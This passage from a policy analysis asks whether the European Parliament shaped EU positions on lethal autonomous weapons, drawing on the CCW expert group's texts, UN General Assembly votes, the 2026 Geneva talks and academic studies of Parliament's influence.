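The obvious alternative to Parliament as a source of the EU's wording is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that drafted elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the treaty's parties asked the group to formulate the elements of this instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", so it could be binding or non-binding. From 2024 the group worked on a draft known as the *rolling text*, which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks.

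The EU used several of the group's phrases after they were already current in Geneva. In October 2025 it repeated "without prejudging its nature", which comes word for word from the 2023 mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates debated the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at the GGE's session of 1–5 September 2025. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), delivered for 42 countries on the last day, noted a "growing convergence" around the concept. The EU had still spoken of "appropriate levels" in November 2024, but it used the phrase debated in Geneva when it spoke in New York seven weeks after the session.

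The two-tier approach was also under discussion before the EU endorsed it in November 2024. In a resolution of 5 November, the First Committee noted the UN Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations "in line with a two-tier approach" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The EU's statement the following week took up the two-tier structure from that passage but not the call for a treaty.

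These dates suggest that the EU took the two-tier approach from the Geneva talks rather than from Parliament. The EU's statements came within weeks of the talks, but three to six years after Parliament's resolutions of 2018 and 2021, which had used different terms.

But EU governments helped write the Geneva text. A Dutch ambassador chaired the group, and 14 EU members were among the 42 countries that Brazil spoke for. An EU government could have proposed a phrase that entered the Geneva draft and later the EU's joint statements, and Parliament might have influenced that government.

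Comparing texts cannot settle whether Parliament influenced the EU's statements. Shared wording would not prove that diplomats had acted on a resolution, since Parliament and the diplomats could have borrowed from campaigners or from each other. Diplomats could also have taken up Parliament's request for prohibitions but chosen different terms that more countries would accept. An official's account of how the EU agreed its statements would be better evidence. On the current evidence, the EU's move towards prohibition meets the first test of influence, a change in the direction Parliament wanted. It does not meet the other two, because no document connects the change to Parliament and the talks in Geneva explain it at least as well.

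### How EU governments voted

The General Assembly's First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. That year 164 countries voted for the resolution, 5 voted against it and 8 abstained, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). No EU government voted against it or abstained.

In 2024 the committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The full General Assembly voted 166 to 3 on 2 December, with 15 abstentions, and EU governments split. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists 22 of them in favour, with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstaining. All five are on the EU's eastern flank, and Ukraine abstained too. The five may have been reluctant to limit weapons that they could need against Russia. They may also have disliked the two days of consultations in New York that the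 2024 resolution added, since the EU's line was that the CCW in Geneva was the right forum. Any of the five could have vetoed a common EU position.

The committee's 2025 resolution passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In 2026 the number in favour rose to 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

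Countries could vote for these resolutions without supporting a ban. In 2023 they asked the Secretary-General for a report, and in 2024 they arranged the New York consultations. In 2025 they called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and later helped to weaken the GGE's report. Sponsoring a resolution took more commitment than voting for one, and few EU governments did it. Austria tabled the 2024 and 2025 resolutions. Belgium, Ireland and Malta co-sponsored both, while Croatia and Cyprus co-sponsored only the first.

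The joint statement that Brazil read out in September 2025 is better evidence of what governments wanted. The countries behind it considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to start. The 14 EU members among them were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. France and Germany matter most, since both have large arms industries. The United Kingdom did not join, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Hungary and three African countries joined in November, bringing the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

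That left 12 EU members outside the statement at the end of 2025, including all five that had abstained in New York. But staying out did not always mean opposition. The Netherlands was chairing the talks and had reason to look neutral, and Croatia, Cyprus and Malta had each co-sponsored at least one of the UN resolutions. Some of the 12 may be among the 30 countries that first backed negotiations in 2026, raising the total to 76 (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

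Even among the 46, not all had asked for the legally binding instrument that Parliament wanted. They were ready to negotiate "an instrument", and Automated Decision Research notes that some of the 76 have not explicitly supported a legally binding one.

In March 2026 the African members of the CCW jointly declared their support for a binding instrument, and in September they called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The EU's joint statements of 2024 and 2025 make neither point, although more than half of EU governments had accepted the draft as a sufficient basis by November 2025. EU governments that wanted to go further did so on their own. At the March session Austria spoke more often than any other country except Russia, and France, Ireland, Italy, Spain and Sweden each spoke at least five times.

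### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires human control and judgment so that users can comply with the law, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

Some points that the EU had supported were lost in the last week. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed the reference to ethical considerations and narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. The EU had mentioned ethical considerations in both of its 2025 texts, and Mogherini had included human rights law in 2018. The group also dropped references to the design and development of weapons.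 Parliament had wanted a ban on development as early as 2014.

The requirement of human control can also be read narrowly. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said at the closing session that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

EU governments reacted differently to the report. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed it as a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions. A week later, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's Review Conference, Austria said the report fell "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted the conference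 to authorise negotiations on a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, and argued that another mandate just to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

The EU's stated aim for 2026 was less specific than Austria's. In its November 2025 working paper, the EU expected the CCW to deliver "concrete results by the end of 2026" but did not define them. A protocol would have met that expectation, and arguably a non-binding text would have too.

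The EU also had to defend its right to speak. All 27 member states are parties to the CCW, but the EU takes part only as an observer. In the week before the Review Conference, Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and that their segment stop if any party objected. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes this as a reaction to the EU's repeated condemnations of the war in Ukraine. Two annual CCW meetings ended without adopting an agenda. Ireland, then holding the presidency of the Council of the EU, said Russia's conditions amounted to "a prospective veto", and Germany and others also objected.

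Countries at the Review Conference agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether the rules will be legally binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Austria did not get the clear mandate for a protocol that it had asked for, and Parliament's 2018 demand for talks on a binding instrument remains unmet. The outcome is compatible with the EU's own wording, an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

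A common EU position supporting a ban might not have changed this result. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia or the United States could have blocked a binding mandate even if all 27 EU governments had demanded one.

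## Evidence from interviews and expert studies

Documents alone cannot show whether EU diplomats acted on Parliament's resolutions, so the accounts of officials who took part are valuable. In *Contested views?*, an article in the journal European Security, Badell and Schmitt (2022) combined documents on the CCW talks from 2013 to 2020 with four interviews with officials from member states, two with EU officials and one with a UN official. They concluded that Parliament was crucial to the exclusion in the European Defence Fund (EDF) but had no effect on what European diplomats did in Geneva. Other analysts also credit Parliament with the exclusion, though they disagree about how much it matters.

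### Why there is no common position

According to Badell and Schmitt, EU governments agreed that autonomous weapons must comply with international humanitarian law and that humans must keep control over the use of force. They disagreed about whether to put these requirements in a treaty. Austria had supported a binding ban from the start. France opposed a preventive ban and in 2017 proposed a non-binding political declaration together with Germany. Germany saw the declaration as a step towards binding rules, while France saw it as the end point.

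An EU official told researchers that the EU delegation in Geneva backed the declaration because it seemed likely to unite the member states. Almost all of them welcomed it, but the unity did not last. By 2020 Germany was working with supporters of a ban, France had declined to join them, and Poland and Hungary had moved closer to the United States, which considered existing law sufficient.

Some governments also did not want the EU to speak for them on autonomous weapons, though for opposite reasons. Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg had formed a group with Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand. They hoped to win over members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, and feared that an EU label would make those countries suspicious. Austria opposed a joint commentary that the EU delegation wanted to submit on the 11 guiding principles adopted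 by the CCW's parties. Other governments, including France, did not want the EU to interfere in a sensitive matter of national security and blocked formal discussions in Brussels.

Parliament's demands for a ban and for a common position therefore worked against each other, because Austria, the government most committed to a ban, thought that acting under an EU label would make one harder to achieve. Parliament still had a good reason to ask for a common position. Badell and Schmitt explain that governments find it hard to go back on a common position once they have signed up to it, as happened with landmines. But in 2018 a common position would have needed France's agreement, so it would probably not have included a ban and might have constrained Austria instead.

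Later events fit the part of this explanation about alliances. In September 2025, 14 EU members backed negotiations in a statement that Brazil read out for 42 countries, not in an EU statement. The part about sovereignty may need updating, because the most reluctant governments may have changed. France was among the 14, while the five EU governments that abstained in the General Assembly in 2024 were all on the eastern flank.

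### What officials said about Parliament's influence

Badell and Schmitt credit Parliament's 2018 resolution with prompting High Representative Federica Mogherini to take up autonomous weapons. They cite her speech to Parliament that September and a European Defence Agency conference she chaired in November. But Mogherini spoke the day before members adopted the resolution, so the speech does not support their claim. She had also convened her panel of technology experts in June. Parliament can take some credit for the speech because it held the debate in which she gave it, and the conference may have been a response to the resolution. Badell and Schmitt cite no interview to support either example.

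They found that neither the resolution nor the EDF negotiations changed what the EU delegation or the national missions did in Geneva, and described the lack of a "feedback loop" between Brussels and Geneva. One reason is that the delegation could present a position only if every member state agreed.

Where governments did change their positions, the study points to influences other than the European Parliament. It names Belgium as the EU country where the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had the most success. In 2018 the Belgian parliament asked its government to work for a binding ban, and Belgium later joined the group of nine.

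This is the best available evidence that Parliament did not influence EU diplomacy, because it comes partly from people who took part in that diplomacy. But seven interviews are few, and four officials cannot speak for all the member states. The authors identify no interviewee as coming from Parliament, so they may have missed MEPs who lobbied ministers from their own parties. They cite a single source, an EU official, for several important points, including how much freedom the delegation had and why it backed the Franco-German declaration. Officials may also prefer to present a policy as their own work.

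The research ended in 2021, three years before the EU endorsed the two-tier approach. It therefore cannot show whether Parliament contributed to that change.

### Other verdicts

Barbé and Badell were more optimistic in an earlier book chapter, *The European Union and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), which used only documents from up to April 2019. They called Parliament a "principled normative actor" and wrote that pressure from its members had produced the first agreement among the EU institutions against funding autonomous weapons. They thought the agreement might lead governments to adopt national rules and support treaty negotiations. Badell and Schmitt found no such effect in Geneva two years later. Many EU governments have since come to support negotiations, but none of the studies discussed here traces that support to the EDF.

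Barbé and Badell also point out that members of Parliament gave up some scrutiny of the fund's future development in the same deal. Because Parliament made this concession to get the exclusion, the exclusion's practical value matters more. Both are academics whose research had Catalan or Spanish public funding, and they have no obvious stake in the issue.

Santopinto is more sceptical. He works at IRIS, a French think tank, and wrote for its defence industry programme, which advises policymakers and industry officials. In his view, Parliament seemed ready to campaign strongly against autonomous weapons in 2018 but softened its position as military AI began to seem unavoidable. He also suspects that members needed a compromise between strict and permissive camps. He expects the EU's limits to have no substantial effect on what companies develop, and warns that the Commission could decide to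 fund autonomous weapons if international competition intensifies.

Badell and Schmitt also noticed that Parliament had softened its position by 2021. If they and Santopinto are right, the governments Parliament was trying to persuade may also have influenced Parliament, moving it closer to their position.

Turek and Article 36, the group that published her paper in April 2024, take the most positive view. They treat the EDF clause as a precedent for a treaty because all 27 governments accepted meaningful human control as a legal test. Article 36 wanted EDF officials to explain to diplomats how they apply the test. Both have an interest in this reading, because Turek works for Parliament and Article 36 campaigns for a treaty. Article 36 also first proposed the term "meaningful human control", which Parliament can claim credit for getting into EU law.

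The precedent is real but has had little visible effect. A government can accept a condition on EU funding without accepting it for its own army. The EU's main UN statements of 2024 and 2025 did not use the term.

Article 36 had been more cautious in March 2021, when its adviser Elizabeth Minor spoke at a joint hearing of SEDE, then still a subcommittee, and Parliament's special committee on AI. In her remarks, *What Europe can do towards regulating autonomous weapons*, Minor (2021) welcomed the resolutions of 2018 and 2021 as "an important signal to the EU and European states". She warned that officials could read the EDF clause narrowly and urged them to interpret it more in line with Parliament's 2018 definition. Although she supported Parliament's position, she presented the resolutions as signals, not as decisions that had changed policy.

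Recent policy papers suggest that Parliament's position is easy to mistake for the EU's. In a May 2025 brief for the European Student Think Tank, Kulueva and Bidas searched for EU documents on autonomous weapons published since July 2023. They found twenty, but the ones that the EU's legislative bodies had adopted contained no definition, so they used the one in Parliament's 2018 resolution. They then criticised it as the EU's outdated definition and proposed adding binding rules to the resolution, which cannot contain any. Their mistake points to a small form of influence, in that outsiders used Parliament's definition because the Council and the Commission had not adopted one.

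In *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, Torregrosa Basco (2026) found an almost complete lack of EU rules on military AI. She suggested attaching conditions to EU research money, including the EDF, to limit the development of very harmful AI systems. The EDF already has such a condition for some autonomous weapons, so her proposal implies that the existing one is too narrow or not widely known. She also wanted the EU to champion a binding international agreement, which is notable in a paper from a military organisation.

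Parliament's weak influence on autonomous weapons policy is typical of EU defence policy. In *Who calls the shots?* (2026), a volume from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, Nicolai von Ondarza concludes that the Council still makes nearly all the decisions, with "little to no role for the European Parliament". Valentin Kreilinger, a researcher at the institute, adds that ordinary members of parliament "have not really fought back yet".

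Parliament controls little of the money involved. It had a vote on the European Defence Industry Programme, which has 1.5 billion euros for 2025 to 2027, but not on the SAFE loans, which make a hundred times as much available.

### Did SEDE restrain military AI or promote it?

None of these analysts credits SEDE with the push for a ban. SEDE's best-documented campaign was for EU spending on defence research. Calcara (2020), in *Emerging Security Technologies and EU Governance*, argues that SEDE and the European Defence Agency (EDA) formed a "discursive coalition", meaning that they promoted the same arguments through reports, hearings and speeches until joint defence research seemed the obvious choice. In the abstract of an earlier conference paper, *The European Defence Agency and the Subcommittee on Security and Defence*, he called the coalition "strange" because it joined an elected body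 with an agency controlled by national governments.

Their case was mainly economic. The EDA argued that national arms markets were too small to sustain competitive companies and that European firms risked becoming subcontractors to American ones. SEDE argued that governments were wasting money by duplicating each other's equipment. In a 2011 report, SEDE member Lisek complained that makers of land and naval equipment were still divided along national lines.

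The campaign coincided with progress on EU defence research. In January 2017, Roger, an EDA director, told SEDE that two EU research schemes had been "just conceptual ideas" when he last spoke there two years earlier (Roger 2017, *Preparatory Action in the field of Defence Research*). One was now running, and the other, a forerunner of the EDF with a budget of 90 million euros, was close to launch.

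Calcara studied documents from 2004 to 2018 and interviewed five people from the Parliament's Subcommittee on Security and Defence (SEDE) and the European Defence Agency, who had reason to emphasise their own importance. The Commission proposed the European Defence Fund and was a major force behind it. His evidence is therefore stronger on SEDE's aims than on its achievements.

SEDE has probably done more to promote military AI than to restrain it. It campaigned for the kind of funding that now supports AI projects, and in its January 2026 resolution on drones it asked for more, provided that a human stays in the loop for lethal force. It also heard from critics such as Minor. But by promoting defence research, it unintentionally helped those who wanted limits, because without an EU defence fund Parliament would have had no law in which to put its exclusion.

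SEDE's chair, Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, told the EDA's magazine in a 2026 interview that the old subcommittee had lacked "any real function". She had campaigned to turn it into a full committee, so she had a reason to play down its earlier work, but the subcommittee did lack any power over laws or budgets. She wants to use the new committee to press governments to cooperate more closely on defence. She also talked about fragmented arms industries and the obstacles to moving troops across borders.

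### A comparison with weapons of mass destruction

Parliament has had a similar experience with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Grip (2013) examined how Parliament used its consultative, budgetary and legislative powers to influence EU policy against the spread of these weapons. The results had been modest, but Grip thought that Parliament's stronger legislative powers could make it an important actor if it overcame some institutional constraints. The EDF exclusion, which Parliament won through legislation, fits that expectation. Parliament had a harder task on autonomous weapons because it was asking governments to create a new prohibition, whereas treaties already restricted weapons of mass destruction.

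Parliament can sometimes use its power over laws and budgets to gain influence over foreign policy. Rosén (2015), in *Striving for Influence*, studied how Parliament won access to sensitive defence documents and a larger role in the foreign policy budget. She found that it appealed to democratic principles and also bargained, linking its demands to matters on which it had formal powers. A defence ministry funded the research, which she did at the University of Oslo.

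Parliament could have tried the same tactic here, for example by delaying the EDF until the Council agreed to discuss a common position. Badell and Schmitt report no such attempt, and neither do Barbé and Badell. The tactic might have put the subject on the Council's agenda, but it would not have removed any government's veto.

### Did Parliament shape policy or only signal a view?

The best argument that Parliament shaped policy is that the EU would probably have no funding exclusion without Parliament. It got governments to accept a legal test that they have avoided in their main joint statements at the UN, and later defence programmes adopted similar terms. Turek, Santopinto, Barbé and Badell, and Badell and Schmitt all credit Parliament with a major part in this, but disagree about the value of the result. Their agreement on Parliament's role is weaker evidence than it appears, because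 Badell co-wrote two of the four studies and all four draw on much the same public record.

Santopinto would reply that the exclusion hardly restricts anyone. That is a good reason to doubt that Parliament has prevented any weapon from being built, but Parliament may still be the reason the exclusion exists. A more serious objection is that governments may have accepted the exclusion because it required them to give up so little. If so, the exclusion is not evidence that Parliament could win a concession that mattered to them.

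The opposing argument is that Parliament only signalled a view. Two of its three main demands concerned diplomacy, and neither has been met. Badell and Schmitt found no effect on diplomats in Geneva. Members could also easily vote for a ban, since they would not have to carry it out. The EPP signed the 2018 resolution although its own draft had not called for a ban.

The 2018 resolution supplied the wording for the EDF amendments, so its effect was not only symbolic. Nobody has documented Parliament influencing the Geneva talks in a similar way. The resolutions may have influenced some governments after Badell and Schmitt finished their research, but campaigners and national parliaments were also pressing for a ban. Crediting the European Parliament would require evidence from inside those governments.
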